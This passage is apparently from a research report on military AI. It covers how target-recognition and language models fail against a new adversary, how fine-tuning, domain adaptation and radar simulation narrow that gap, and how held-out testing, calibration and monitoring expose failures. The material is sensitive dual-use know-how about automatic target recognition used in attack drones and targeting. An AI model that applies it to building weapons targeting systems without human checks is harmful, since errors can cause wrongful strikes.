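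Geological differences give reason to doubt that a model trained on Gaza would work well in Lebanon. JINSA notes that Hamas dug its tunnels through soft, sandy soil, while Hezbollah spent years cutting a handful of cross-border tunnels through bedrock. The surface changes that reveal digging in Gaza may not appear in Lebanon. Israel could still reuse the programs that collect and combine data, and train new models for each adversary.

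### Language models and the names of countries

Armed forces also want to use large language models to read intercepted messages and suggest courses of action, and the training text can create the same kind of skew. The Noon Post, citing the Guardian, says that Unit 8200 developed a language model from large quantities of Palestinian text and audio, and that it can reportedly understand Palestinian dialects and infer what speakers intend. Those dialects differ from the Arabic of Iraq or Yemen, and Iranians mostly speak Persian. Even within one language, Israeli language tools had trouble with slang, according to The Jerusalem Post.

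Researchers can test a model's advice on crises by changing only the name of the country in a scenario. Jensen and colleagues (2025), most of them at CSIS, did this in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*. Experts wrote 400 scenarios about military escalation, intervention, international cooperation and alliances. The researchers then compared the actions that seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Chinese model Qwen2 72B, recommended for different states.

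All seven models showed some differences between countries, often recommending less escalation and less intervention for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smallest Llama model gave significantly more escalatory advice than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have replaced all seven, so the results don't show how a current model would answer.

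If these differences are errors, they could mislead planners. A model playing China in a war game might be more restrained than China's real leaders, and the same model might advise Washington to act more forcefully than it would advise Beijing to in the same position.

But the differences may not be errors. A country's name implies facts that the scenario leaves out, such as its nuclear weapons, alliances, bases and distance from the crisis. The United States can send a carrier group, which most other states cannot do. The models may also reflect history, since the United States and Britain have intervened far from home more often in recent decades than China has. That history would be a reasonable basis for forecasting what each state will do but a poor one for advising what each ought to do, and a model may not distinguish between the two.

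Changing the country names in a test can make the scenario implausible. *Geopolitical Biases in LLMs* (Salnikov et al., 2025) asked models to judge rival national accounts of historical events, and in some tests swapped the labels showing which country held which view. The models sometimes became more biased and sometimes detected that the labels didn't fit. In the second case, an answer that changes with the country's name reflects historical knowledge.

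To separate bias from real differences between countries, researchers need an estimate of how much the right answer should change. In a hypothetical example, a model recommends a blockade in 60% of scenarios when the acting country is the United States and in 40% when it is China. If experts who see the same scenarios also recommend a blockade more often for the United States, by 15 points, only 5 of the model's 20 points need another explanation. Experts are an imperfect standard, though, because they may have formed their views from much the same books and newspapers the model was trained on. Researchers could instead invent a country and describe its forces and alliances, which would remove the effect of a familiar name but also the knowledge of real states that planners want from the model.

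## Can more data, synthetic data or retraining close the gap?

More data can close much of the gap, but the most effective methods need images that a force is unlikely to have when it first faces a new adversary. Engineers can train a recognition model further on labelled images of the new vehicles, adapt it with unlabelled images, or simulate images from drawings and photographs. Published tests of these methods mostly change the sensor, the scene or the variant of a vehicle, so they give only indirect evidence of how well the methods work when the model faces a different army.

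### Fine-tuning on labelled images

Fine-tuning means training a network further on new labelled examples. Engineers usually replace the network's last layer with one that has an output for each class it must now recognise, then train on the new images in small steps. The network already responds to edges, textures and shapes, so it needs fewer labelled images than one that starts from random weights.

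Many engineers now start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on millions or billions of images, usually without labels. In one common pretraining method, the network receives two differently cropped or distorted copies of a picture and learns to describe both with similar lists of numbers, called features. *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery* (Inkawhich, 2025), a study for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, tested how well such models handle radar images.

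Full fine-tuning of DINOv2, one of the models he tested, changes all 86 million of its weights. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes each original weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 768 rows and 768 columns, B has three columns and A has three rows, training adjusts 4,608 numbers instead of 589,824. Inkawhich used LoRA to train models on a few labelled images of each of the 40 civilian vehicle types in ATRNet-STAR. Their accuracy depended heavily on the number of images and on the pretraining:

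| Pretraining | 10 images per type | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pictures (DINOv2) | 14.8% | 39.7% | 61.5% | 91.8% |
| Web pictures, then about 110,000 unlabelled radar images | 22.1% | 45.5% | 60.5% | 90.1% |
| The same, plus 68,000 unlabelled images from ATRNet-STAR | 51.7% | 74.3% | 82.7% | 96.1% |

Pretraining on other radar images helped when there were 50 labelled images per type or fewer, but not when there were 100 or more. The conditions were favourable because the labelled images came from the same scenes and angles as the test images. A force would struggle to get 500 labelled images of a rare missile launcher, let alone from every direction. Ordinary photographs resemble web pictures more than radar images do, so TNO's 50 or so per class might be more useful than the same number of radar images, but Inkawhich did not test that.

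Pretraining on imagery that resembles military data does not always help. Inkawhich compared two versions of DINOv3, one trained on about 1.7 billion web pictures and the other on about 500 million satellite photographs. Without fine-tuning, the web version averaged 30.8% across ten radar tests and the satellite version averaged 25.6%. He suspects that satellite pictures teach a model about scenes, whereas web pictures teach it about objects.

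Shaya found a different weakness in SARATR-X, a model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. When he fine-tuned it on MSTAR images with the vehicle blacked out, it correctly identified the missing vehicle 79.2% of the time, about six points more than the network pretrained on photographs. With whole images, it scored 16.8% on ATRNet-STAR's new scenes, so radar pretraining had not solved the problem of changing scenes.

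Pretrained models also do poorly on military video. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 80 videos of people, civilian cars and military vehicles such as the T-72 and BMP-1. The videos came from a French military site and a Norwegian test facility. Only members of a European research consortium have them, so no public model could have been trained on them.

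Most of the detectors had learned from everyday photographs, and they only had to label each object "person" or "vehicle". Even so, the best average precision was just under 30%. Liezenga and colleagues concluded that training on military images is still crucial. Larger models did better than smaller ones, but the team left out the largest versions of some because they required too many resources to train, so a higher score may be possible.

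Photographs may help where labelled radar images are scarce. *Cross-modal learning for SAR target recognition using optical vision foundation models* (2026) describes a way to train a radar classifier so that its features for each vehicle type move closer to those an optical model produces from photographs of the same type. Photographs of a new enemy tank are usually easier to get than radar images, but the classifier still needs some labelled radar images.

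### Adapting with unlabelled images

In the opening weeks of a war, a force may have plenty of imagery of the enemy but few people to label it. Domain adaptation combines labelled images from the old conditions with unlabelled images from the new ones.

Engineers can translate the old images into the style of the new. In *Deep Transductive Transfer Learning for Automatic Target Recognition*, Sami, Nasrabadi and Rao (2023) used labelled infrared pictures of ten types of target, including the T-72 and a pickup, and treated ordinary pictures of the same types as unlabelled. They trained one network to turn infrared pictures into ordinary-looking ones and another to turn them back. A "discriminator" network was trained to distinguish translated pictures from real ones, which pushed the translations to be more realistic. The training also penalised any difference between an original picture and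 its round-trip copy, to discourage the translation from changing one vehicle into another. A translated picture of a T-72 keeps its label, so the team could use it to train a classifier for ordinary pictures.

That classifier was right 71.6% of the time on real pictures, compared with 99.2% for the infrared classifier on infrared ones. Labels for 1% of the ordinary pictures raised accuracy to 80.2%, and labels for 10% raised it to 94.9%. Even 1% may be more than a thousand images, because the full collection has 97 ordinary videos of 1,800 frames each. Sami and colleagues also split the data at random, so neighbouring frames of one video could be in both the training and test sets. They give no score for the infrared classifier on ordinary pictures, so it is unclear how much the translation helped.

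Another approach leaves the pictures unchanged and makes the network's features more alike across sensors. VS, Poster and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Meta-UDA* on pictures from the same US Army collection, with labels for the ordinary pictures but none for the infrared ones. They attached small classifiers that predict from the features which sensor took a picture. Training improves these classifiers but reverses the sign of their corrections before passing them to the main network, so the main network learns features that do not reveal the sensor. It also keeps training on the labelled pictures to find vehicles.

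Over distances of one to five kilometres, average precision rose from 5.2% to 9.1%, while a reference detector reached 71.4%. The reference detector was probably trained on labelled infrared pictures, but the paper gives two inconsistent descriptions of it. At one kilometre, where the vehicles are large and clear, the method raised average precision from 32.2% to 41.9%, but the score for the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun fell from 6.0% to 1.5%.

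Both experiments used the same vehicle types in the old and new images. A new adversary would make alignment harder, because its mix of vehicle types would be different. Suppose missile launchers were 20% of vehicles in the old images and are 50% in the new ones (invented figures). If alignment worked perfectly, the features would have the same distribution in both sets, so the classifier would label 20% of the vehicles as launchers in both. At least 30% of the new vehicles would then be launchers labeled as something else. A type missing from the old data has no label, so alignment would tend to merge it with a familiar type.

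Inkawhich had more success when he used unlabelled images for further pretraining. Adding the 68,000 images from ATRNet-STAR more than doubled accuracy with ten labelled images per type. When the training labels came only from simple scenes, it also raised accuracy in new scenes from 27.1% to 47.6%. He points out that the 68,000 included some of the new-scene test images, without their labels. That would be unfair in a test of how well a model performs on unseen images, but a force could do the same by collecting images of the enemy and pretraining on them before anyone labels them.

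However, the 68,000 images were already cropped around a vehicle. A force would first have to find the vehicles in its raw imagery, and if its detector missed unfamiliar types, those types would be missing from the pretraining data too.

### Simulating an adversary's vehicles

Simulation needs no sensor images of the new adversary. An engineer takes a 3D model of a vehicle and assigns materials to its surfaces. Software then calculates the radar echo from each direction and adds the blur and noise of the real radar. Every image comes with a correct label. In 2022 Camus and colleagues simulated the ten MSTAR vehicles, using one ready-made model of each from the internet. They produced 2,160 views of each vehicle in two weeks on two ordinary computers.

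In earlier work, Inkawhich and others trained networks on the simulated images in SAMPLE and identified real vehicles with up to 91% accuracy. But SAMPLE's makers had modelled the exact vehicles that the radar imaged, and had corrected the models using notes and photographs from the measurements. They had also shifted each real image to line up with its simulated counterpart, which requires already knowing which vehicle the image shows.

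Camus and colleagues had no such information, and their models contained errors. The bulldozer's blade was raised in the simulation but lay on the ground in reality, the ZIL-131 truck lacked its front winch, and a log on the back of the ZSU-23-4 had the radar properties of metal. When they trained a network on the simulated images with the method that had scored 91% on SAMPLE, it identified only 20% of the real MSTAR vehicles, compared with 10% for guessing. Training had seemed to go well, so they would not have noticed the problem without real images to test on.

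Their simulator could have been at fault, so they also made SAMPLE's own test more realistic by undoing the alignment and adding other variants of the T-72 and the BMP-2. The best of the earlier methods then scored 49%, or 66% if they also shifted the training images at random. Much of the original success had evidently depended on simulated vehicles that matched the real ones in shape and position.

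### How randomisation and adversarial training raised accuracy

Camus and colleagues got much better results by varying their simulated images, a technique called domain randomisation. Each time an image came up in training, the program chose new random values for the brightness and texture of the ground, the sensor noise, the resolution and the vehicle's position. It also deleted a random half of the brightest points on the vehicle. If the variation is wide enough, the model may treat a real image as one more variation. Randomising the ground also prevents the model from using it as a shortcut to identify the vehicle.

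They combined this with adversarial training, which uses images altered to be as difficult as possible for the network. Let x be an image and L the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answer is. The gradient ∇L is the direction in which changing the pixels increases the loss fastest. The altered image is

x′ = x + ε ∇L / ‖∇L‖

where ε sets the size of the change. The network then trains on x′ with the original label, which discourages it from relying on fragile details in a few pixels.

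The complete method identified 75.3% of the real vehicles. To see which parts mattered, Camus and colleagues removed them one after another:

| Version | Accuracy on real images |
|---|---|
| Complete method | 75.3% |
| Without averaging over 20 shifted copies of each test image | 74.2% |
| Also without averaging over ten networks | 73.4% |
| Also with a smaller network | 66.7% |
| Also without adversarial training | 50.5% |
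| Also without randomising the ground, noise and resolution | 25.5% to 43.1% |
| Also without random shifts of position | 19.3% to 23.5% |

The ranges in the last two rows depend on how bright the engineers made the simulated ground. Randomisation added 7 points when the fixed brightness was close to that of the real images and 25 points when it was far off, so it is most useful to a force that knows little about the terrain. The table doesn't give each part's separate value, because that might depend on the order in which the parts are removed.

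Accuracy also varied widely between vehicles. The network recognised the 2S1 howitzer 96% of the time but the BRDM-2 scout car only 48%, the BTR-60 59% and the ZIL-131 66%. Errors in the 3D models may explain some of this variation. But the network recognised the T-62 and the bulldozer more than 80% of the time despite faults in their models, and Camus and colleagues list no particular fault for the BRDM-2. A force could not have predicted from the quality of its 3D models that the network would miss the BRDM-2 about half the time.

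### Was the simulation better than real images?

The most encouraging result comes from a comparison with the variant experiment described earlier, in which networks trained on real images of one T-72 and one BMP-2 had to recognise others:

| Training images | T-72 | BMP-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Real images of the same vehicle | 93.4% | 80.5% |
| Real images of a different variant | 71.6% | 67.7% |
| Simulated images with randomisation and adversarial training | 77.2% | 80.2% |

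The simulated images gave better results than real images of the wrong variant, and for the BMP-2 they did almost as well as real images of the right one. This suggests that variety can make up for some lack of realism. A network trained on only one real tank can memorise that tank's fittings, whereas randomised images make it harder to rely on any single detail. If the result holds for other vehicles, a force might train a better network on rough simulations than on radar images of the one tank it has captured.

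Two classes are too few to answer the question, and the T-72 result depends on which tank the force captured. Networks trained on T-72 no. S7 averaged 77.6% on the other two tanks, slightly better than the simulation, while those trained on no. 132 averaged 65%.

The networks being compared also differed in more than the source of their images. Those trained on real images used an older design without randomisation or adversarial training, and had about 260 images per vehicle instead of 2,160. A fairer test would apply the same training method to both kinds of image.

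In another test, with five vehicle types and only 386 training images, the rough models with randomisation scored 64%, while the best earlier method scored 55% with SAMPLE's more accurate models. With 2,215 images, the rough models reached 79%. The training methods differed here too, so some of the advantage may come from the method rather than the images.

When the number of training images is fixed, adding variety leaves fewer images of each kind. In Shaya's tests with 230 images per vehicle type, accuracy at a depression angle of 45° was 71.0% when all the training images came from 30°, but 63.9% when half of them came from 15°. The 15° images had replaced more useful ones from 30°. Simulation reduces this problem because additional images are easy to produce.

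### Better simulators and real backgrounds

*Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, from October 2025, shows that realism also matters. Camus and others compared MOCEM, the simulator from the 2022 study, with the newer Salsa, using the same 3D models. MOCEM identifies shapes that produce strong echoes, such as flat plates and right-angled corners, and calculates their effect with formulas. Salsa traces individual rays as they bounce up to five times. Networks trained on MOCEM images identified 80.6% of the real MSTAR vehicles, compared with 86.4% for Salsa images and 87.9% for both together.

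Accuracy on the BRDM-2 rose to around 90%, but accuracy on the T-72 stayed at 76.1%. The networks mistook a fifth of the T-72 images for the T-62, a similar tank. If the two tanks counted as one class, accuracy on that class would be 92.1%. The combined class would be enough for an analyst who wants to know whether tanks are present, but not for one who wants to identify a unit by its equipment.

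The French defence ministry paid for this work, and Scalian, the company that develops both simulators, has a commercial interest in good results. The team has also tested on MSTAR since at least 2022 and may have made choices that happen to suit that dataset. It reports similar results with other vehicles and another radar in a blind test, where the engineers never saw the test images, but gives no figures. Those figures would be stronger evidence than a further gain of a point or two on MSTAR.

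A force that cannot image the enemy's vehicles may still be able to image the terrain. Camus, Louvigné and colleagues (2024), in *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection*, inserted simulated vehicles and their radar shadows into real images of the ground. Their best detector found real vehicles with an average precision of 91.4% when its box had to overlap the correct one by at least a quarter, and 83.2% when the required overlap was half. However, the training and test backgrounds both came from the MSTAR dataset, so the experiment did not test the detector in a new theatre. The detector also located vehicles without identifying their type.

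### Why a closed gap reopens

An adversary can make training data out of date by repainting, modifying or concealing its equipment. In *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, a 2022 technical note from the US Army's engineering research centre, Yu and Chopra found that physical changes to a vehicle's appearance made a network less accurate. They used smartphone photographs of 1/35-scale plastic models of the Bradley and a mortar carrier, so their results are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in the field.

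More pictures of real launchers will not stop a model from labelling a convincing decoy "missile launcher", because the model has matched the decoy's appearance correctly. If an enemy adds 30 decoys to 10 real launchers and the model flags them all, only a quarter of its alerts are correct. Engineers need another sensor that can distinguish decoys from real launchers, or labelled examples of the decoys, but a new enemy's decoys may differ from the last one's.

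An enemy that notices which of its vehicles survive will copy whatever protected them, so a model's error can grow fastest on the equipment that the force most wants to find. The force must therefore keep retraining the model throughout the war.

Ukrainian companies can retrain their small models quickly, but public accounts rarely give the length of a full cycle, which includes filming the changed vehicles, cleaning and labeling the footage, training and checking the new model, and loading it onto the drones. For companies that rely on Avengers Labs, the delayed release of footage lengthens the cycle.

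Suppose an enemy changes the look of its vehicles every 30 days and a new model reaches the front 10 days after each change (invented figures). The model in use would be outdated a third of the time. If each new model took 30 days to arrive, the one in use would always be one change behind. An outdated model would be less accurate but still useful, because its training would still apply to vehicles that had not changed.

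### Losing accuracy on earlier adversaries

Retraining a model on a new adversary can make it worse at recognising the old one, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce errors on the current images. If those images show only the new adversary, training does nothing to preserve what the model learned about the old one.

No published study measures whether retraining a model for one army makes it worse on another, but Liezenga and colleagues found a similar effect with camera viewpoints. They fine-tuned their detectors on VisDrone, a set of civilian drone images from Chinese cities and suburbs. All the types of detector improved on military footage filmed from drones, but fine-tuning reduced performance on footage filmed from the ground. A test using only drone footage would have missed this decline. Most of the test footage was filmed from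 the ground, so the fine-tuned detectors did slightly worse overall.

Partial retraining carries a similar risk. In Shaya's experiment with unfamiliar angles, training on new images of 30 vehicle types reduced accuracy on the 10 types without new images. Accuracy on those 10 types fell from 71.0% to 68.6% when the new angle was 15° away, and from 41.0% to 28.7% when it was 30° away. By analogy, if a force collected new pictures of tanks in a second theatre but none of launchers, its retrained model might mistake more launchers for tanks.

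Freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones, as LoRA does, can preserve some of the earlier learning. When Inkawhich adapted his best radar model with LoRA, it was right 47.6% of the time in new scenes, compared with 33.9% after full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning did better for SARATR-X, so the benefit depends on the model. A force could also use LoRA to keep a separate set of added weights for each adversary and switch between them. But someone would have to choose the right set, which could be difficult if two adversaries fought side by side.

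A model can also look up old examples instead of storing everything in its weights. *SAR-RAG* (2026) describes a system that searches a database for radar images similar to a new one and gives them to a language model that can interpret images. The model's recognition was better with the lookup than without it. In principle, engineers could add images of a new enemy's vehicles to the database without overwriting anything about the old ones.

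The simplest protection is to mix old images into each new round of training, which requires keeping them. A foreign company that adapted a model from Avengers Labs to another adversary could mix in the Ukrainian images only if Ukraine let it bring the new data onto the platform.

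## How can testing find the failure before a model is used?

A force can find much of the failure before using a model by testing it on an adversary, place or sensor missing from the training data, and reporting that score separately. An average over all the test images can hide the problem. Suppose a model is right on 95% of 900 images of one adversary's vehicles and 60% of 100 images of another's. Its overall score is 91.5% (915 of 1,000 images).

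That score is accurate for a war in which the two adversaries' vehicles appear in the same nine-to-one ratio. If the ratio were reversed, the model would be right 63.5% of the time.

The average can also mislead engineers choosing between versions of a model. A new version that scored 97% on the first adversary and 50% on the second would score 92.3% overall. It would look like an improvement, although it did worse on the adversary that the model already recognised badly.

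Engineers can report a separate score for each adversary, theatre and sensor, and pay most attention to the lowest. With many small groups, though, one will score badly by chance. If a model has a true accuracy of 90% on every group and engineers test it on 20 groups of 100 images each, the lowest score will typically be about 84%. Retesting the lowest-scoring group on new images would show whether the weakness is real.

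### Holding out a whole adversary

Even separate scores for each adversary overstate how well a model will do on a new one if the training set includes every adversary. This usually happens when engineers choose test images at random, because each adversary, and often each individual vehicle, appears in both the training and test sets. In a held-out-adversary test, engineers instead put every image of one adversary in the test set, train the model on the rest, and repeat this for each adversary in turn. The same procedure works for theatres, seasons and sensors.

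The held-out images must play no part in building the model, so engineers should choose the final network and its alarm thresholds using images of the other adversaries. A foundation model makes this harder because it may have learned from web photographs of the held-out tank before the engineers received it. Private footage, such as the consortium videos that Liezenga and colleagues used, avoids this problem.

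A low score on a held-out adversary may still have another cause, such as unfamiliar ground. To separate the two, engineers need images of both adversaries in both theatres. In this invented example, they trained the model only on the old adversary in the old theatre:

| | Old theatre | New theatre |
|---|---|---|
| Old adversary | 95% | 80% |
| New adversary | 75% | 50% |

Changing only the theatre lowers the score by 15 points and changing only the adversary lowers it by 20, but changing both lowers it by 45. The extra 10 points come from the combination, perhaps because an unfamiliar vehicle is harder to pick out from unfamiliar ground. A force that had only the 50% score would know that the model was poor, but not whether to collect more pictures of vehicles or of landscape. Most field reports about Maven give only that kind of score. The 75% cell is the hardest to fill, because the force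 has to obtain the new adversary's vehicle and film it in the old theatre.

### A worked test with public radar images

SAMPLE, with its five Soviet-designed and five American vehicle types, could support a small held-out test in which the American army plays the new adversary. The labels would have to be coarse, such as "tank" instead of "T-72", and only two of them have examples on both sides:

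| Coarse label | Soviet-designed, for training | US-designed, for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Tank | T-72 | M1, M60 |
| Troop carrier | BMP-2, BTR-70 | M2 |
| Self-propelled howitzer | 2S1 | none |
| Anti-aircraft gun | ZSU-23-4 | none |
| Truck or cargo carrier | none | M35, M548 |

According to Camus and colleagues, SAMPLE has 806 pairs of real and simulated images for training, at depression angles of 14° to 16°, and 539 pairs for testing, at 17°. Engineers could train a network on the real training images of the T-72, BMP-2 and BTR-70, then give it three tests of increasing difficulty. The first would use the 17° images of the same three vehicles. The second would use the other T-72s and BMP-2s from MSTAR, which Camus and colleagues have already combined with SAMPLE in an experiment. The third would use the M1, M60 and M2. The drop in accuracy between the second and third tests would give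 a rough estimate of how much accuracy the network loses on another army's vehicles, beyond what it loses on a different vehicle of a type it was trained on.

Since two of the three American vehicles are tanks, a network that always answered "tank" would be right about two-thirds of the time. Engineers should therefore calculate accuracy separately for tanks and troop carriers and average the two, which would give that network 50%. They could also use the four types without a counterpart to check whether the network's confidence is low when a vehicle fits neither label.

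The test would still be very limited because it would include only three American vehicles, one of each type, however many images the engineers used. The BTR-70 has wheels and the M2 has tracks, so a network might learn that wheels indicate a troop carrier and call the M2 a tank. That would be a real error, but the choice of labels would be part of the cause. The American vehicles probably also stood on different ground. Simulated images of all six vehicles on identical ground could show how much the ground affected the results.

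SAMPLE covers only compass angles from 10° to 80°, so it also leaves out views from directly in front, behind or the side. Camus and colleagues think these views may be the hardest, so a good result on SAMPLE might not hold at all angles.

### How many images are enough?

A score from a small test set is only a rough estimate. If a model is right on a proportion p of n independent images, the margin of error at 95% confidence is approximately

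1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n]

For 60 correct answers out of 100, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or about 10 percentage points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be between 50% and 70%. That margin is small enough to show that the model does worse on the second adversary in the opening example, where it scored 35 points lower than on the first, but too large to choose between two models that score 60% and 65%. Engineers would need about 370 images to halve the margin to 5 points.

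The formula fails when the model makes no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. Engineers can instead calculate how high the error rate e could be before a perfect score became unlikely. The chance of n independent trials without an error is (1 − e)ⁿ. For 300 trials, this falls to 5% when e is about 1%. A perfect score on 300 images therefore supports an error rate below about 1%, but only if the images are independent.

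Neighbouring frames of one video are not independent, because a model that recognises a tank in one will probably recognise it in the next. If 300 test images show ten vehicles, with 30 nearly identical frames of each, the engineers have in effect run ten trials. A perfect score on ten trials is compatible with an error rate as high as 26%.

Most real test sets fall between these extremes. Let m be the number of images of each vehicle and ρ the correlation between the model's results on two images of the same vehicle, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). The effective number of independent images is

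n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If a test set has 30 images of each of ten vehicles, and images of the same vehicle have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 images are equivalent to about 19 independent ones. More images of the same vehicles would hardly raise that number, but ten more vehicles with 30 images each would double it. MSTAR's test images show only 14 vehicles, so a score of 99% measures accuracy on those vehicles precisely but is weak evidence about others of the same types.

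### Checking the model's confidence

Analysts could work around many errors if the model's confidence dropped whenever it was likely to be wrong. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of its answers at 80% confidence are correct. The Air Force's "confidently wrong" model had confidence about 65 percentage points too high.

To measure calibration, engineers sort the model's answers into bands by confidence. In each band b they compare the average confidence, conf(b), with the share of correct answers, acc(b). The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers n_b in each band out of N in total:

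ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

For example, a model might give 600 answers with an average confidence of 95% and get 570 right, and give 400 answers with an average confidence of 80% and get 240 right. Its confidence matches its accuracy in the first band but exceeds it by 20 points in the second. The ECE is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 20, or 8 points.

Expected calibration error (ECE) can hide a model's failure on one adversary, just as an average score can. If the model in the opening example gave every answer with 91.5% confidence, its ECE over the whole test set would be zero, yet it would be 31.5 points too confident about the second adversary. Engineers therefore need to measure calibration separately for each held-out group.

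A common correction for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by a number T before the softmax formula turns them into probabilities. In the earlier example of a Type 99 tank with scores of 4, 1 and 0, the network gave the T-72 a probability of 94%. With T = 2, the scores become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the probability falls to 74%. The T-72 remains the top answer, so accuracy does not change. Engineers choose the T that makes the probabilities best fit the validation images, which usually come from the old conditions, so that T may be wrong for a new adversary.

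Another approach is an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately from different random starting points. Suppose three of five networks give the T-72 a probability of 90% and the other two give it 10%. The average is 58%, so the analyst can see that the identification is doubtful. Monte Carlo dropout is a substitute that takes less computation. It runs one network several times with different parts randomly switched off.

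Diet and colleagues review several comparisons of these methods on altered images. In one, ensembles performed best, and five networks were enough. In another, ensembles did slightly better than the other methods, but no method's confidence fell enough as the images got worse. Networks in an ensemble usually learn from the same images, so they can all learn the same shortcut and agree on a wrong answer.

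Diet and colleagues also tested dropout on road-traffic images. For rain, it worked better in the layers that respond to image features, but for fog and unusual objects it had to be in the last layers. An engineer would therefore need some idea of what will change in the images before choosing where to put dropout. Camouflage and new vehicle types might call for different placements, but the study did not cover military images.

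### Recognising the unfamiliar

Open-set recognition lets a model label an input "unknown". The simplest version is a confidence threshold like the one described earlier. In their 2022 experiment for the US Army Research Laboratory, Safaei and colleagues added a second check. Their network first picked the closest of the five vehicle types it was trained to recognize. A separate yes-or-no classifier for that type then decided whether the picture belonged to it. Each classifier learned from pictures of its own type and the pictures of other types that were hardest for it to reject.

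The network had to sort pictures into the five known types or "unknown", which covered three types it had never seen. On ordinary pictures taken from up to 3,000 metres, it was right 86.3% of the time, compared with 81.1% for a simple threshold. On thermal pictures, it was right 86.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% for the threshold. On ordinary pictures taken from 3,000 metres, an older method called OpenMax did slightly better than the network, at 81.8% to 81.2%.

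Measured by how often a known vehicle scores higher than an unknown one, Safaei and colleagues' method beat simple confidence by only 0.2 points on ordinary pictures and 0.9 on thermal ones. That measure does not depend on a threshold, so much of the method's advantage may have come from a better threshold. The threshold is also the part most likely to be wrong in a new theatre.

Out-of-distribution detection is broader, since it is meant to flag any input unlike the training data, whether the difference is in the vehicle, the weather or the sensor. Many detectors compare the network's features for a new picture with its features for the training pictures and raise an alarm if the distance is large. This depends on the network having learned the right features. If it recognises vehicles largely by the ground around them, an unknown launcher parked on familiar ground may not raise the alarm.

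Even a detector with good features would miss other failures. If both sides drive the same tank, the picture contains no sign that the old label "enemy" no longer applies. The detector would also miss a change in base rate, because each picture is familiar and only the proportions have changed. A new tank may resemble an old one so closely that the detector accepts it.

The opposite failure is to flag almost everything. Suppose 2% of vehicles belong to unknown types, and a detector flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest (invented figures). Out of 1,000 vehicles, analysts receive 18 unknown and 98 known ones. If snow or a new camera makes most pictures look slightly odd, the detector might flag half the known vehicles, and the queue would grow to about 500. The model might have labelled many of those pictures correctly. Engineers should therefore test the detector on held-out theatres as well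 as held-out vehicles, and count its false alarms.

### Watching the model in use

No test covers everything, so a force also needs to monitor the model after it goes into service. Software can detect some warning signs without knowing the correct answers, by tracking the average brightness of the pictures, the model's confidence and the share of vehicles it assigns to each type. If the model suddenly labels twice as many vehicles "T-72", either the enemy has brought up more tanks or the model has started to make mistakes, and an analyst has to find out which.

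To measure accuracy, analysts must label some of the new pictures themselves. Checking a random sample of the model's alerts each week would show fairly quickly if many were wrong. It would not reveal the vehicles the model had missed, because these produce no alerts. To find those, analysts would have to search footage in which the model had found nothing. In an area where only 0.5% of vehicles are military, they would need to look at about 2,000 vehicles to find ten military ones. Few forces will have the staff for this during a war. Analysts could sample more heavily from places where other intelligence suggests the enemy is present, but the sample would then no longer represent the whole area.

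A force also has to decide in advance what to do when the warning signs appear. It might go back to an earlier version of the model, limit the model to the label "vehicle" or return the work to analysts. The last option works only if enough analysts are available and have time to think, and forces often adopt these models because they have too few analysts. No analyst can check the targets of an attack drone that has lost its radio link, so its designers have to choose whether it should attack or hold fire when an identification is uncertain.

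### When the enemy's equipment is unavailable

A force often cannot film the vehicles of the adversary that worries it most, so it may be unable to test a model where accuracy matters most. It can still leave a different adversary, one it has footage of, out of the training data and test the model on that footage. If accuracy collapses, the force has good reason not to trust the model on the adversary it cannot film. High accuracy is weaker evidence that the model will work there, because the adversary it cannot film may differ more from the training data.

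The number of armies limits this method more than the number of images does. Suppose a model scores 85%, 80%, 62% and 58% on four held-out adversaries (invented figures). The average is about 71%, but if the scores for different armies follow a bell curve, the 95% prediction range for a fifth army runs from about 24% to 100%. Thousands more images of the first four armies would barely narrow that range.

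Testing on surrogates can bring the test closer to the adversary's real equipment. For example, China has sold its VT-4 tank to Thailand and Pakistan, so a friendly owner might let engineers film one. But the VT-4 is an export model, and the Chinese army's own tanks differ from it. Even individual T-72s differ enough to change a network's accuracy greatly, so a close surrogate could still give a misleadingly good or bad score.

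A force with a few real images of the adversary must decide whether to use them for training or testing. Fifty images would improve the model only modestly, and as a test set they would give a margin of error of about plus or minus 14 points around a score of 60%. Engineers could instead use them for both, by training on 40 and testing on 10, then rotating until every image had been used in a test. They would have to keep all the images of one vehicle in the same group, and they would no longer have a test set they had never seen.

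Simulated images can fill some gaps in the test data, especially rare angles and weather. But a simulated test shares the simulator's mistakes, and if the training images came from the same simulator, the score may be far too high. Simulation is therefore better for finding a model's weaknesses than for proving that the model is ready.

The remaining option is to approve the model only for the conditions in which it has passed testing, which engineers call its operational design domain. A force might approve a model to identify Russian vehicles by day in eastern Europe, and elsewhere let it only mark possible vehicles for an analyst. This restriction gives up much of the model's benefit at the start of a new war, when commanders most want help. An adversary can also take the model outside its domain, even within the approved region, by fitting new armour or buying different tanks. And if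 an area would otherwise go unsearched, a commander may reasonably prefer to use a model that finds 60% of vehicles, provided that people check what it finds.

### What official guidance requires

American policy already includes the idea of testing on unfamiliar data. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) took effect on 9 December 2024 and covers operational testing, which checks whether a system works in realistic conditions. It distinguishes four data sets:

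| Data set | Use | Do developers see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Fitting the model | Yes |
| Validation, from the same population as the training set | Checking learning and tuning settings | Yes |
| Test, possibly from the same population | Assessing the trained model | Yes |
| Independent test | Evaluating operational performance | No |

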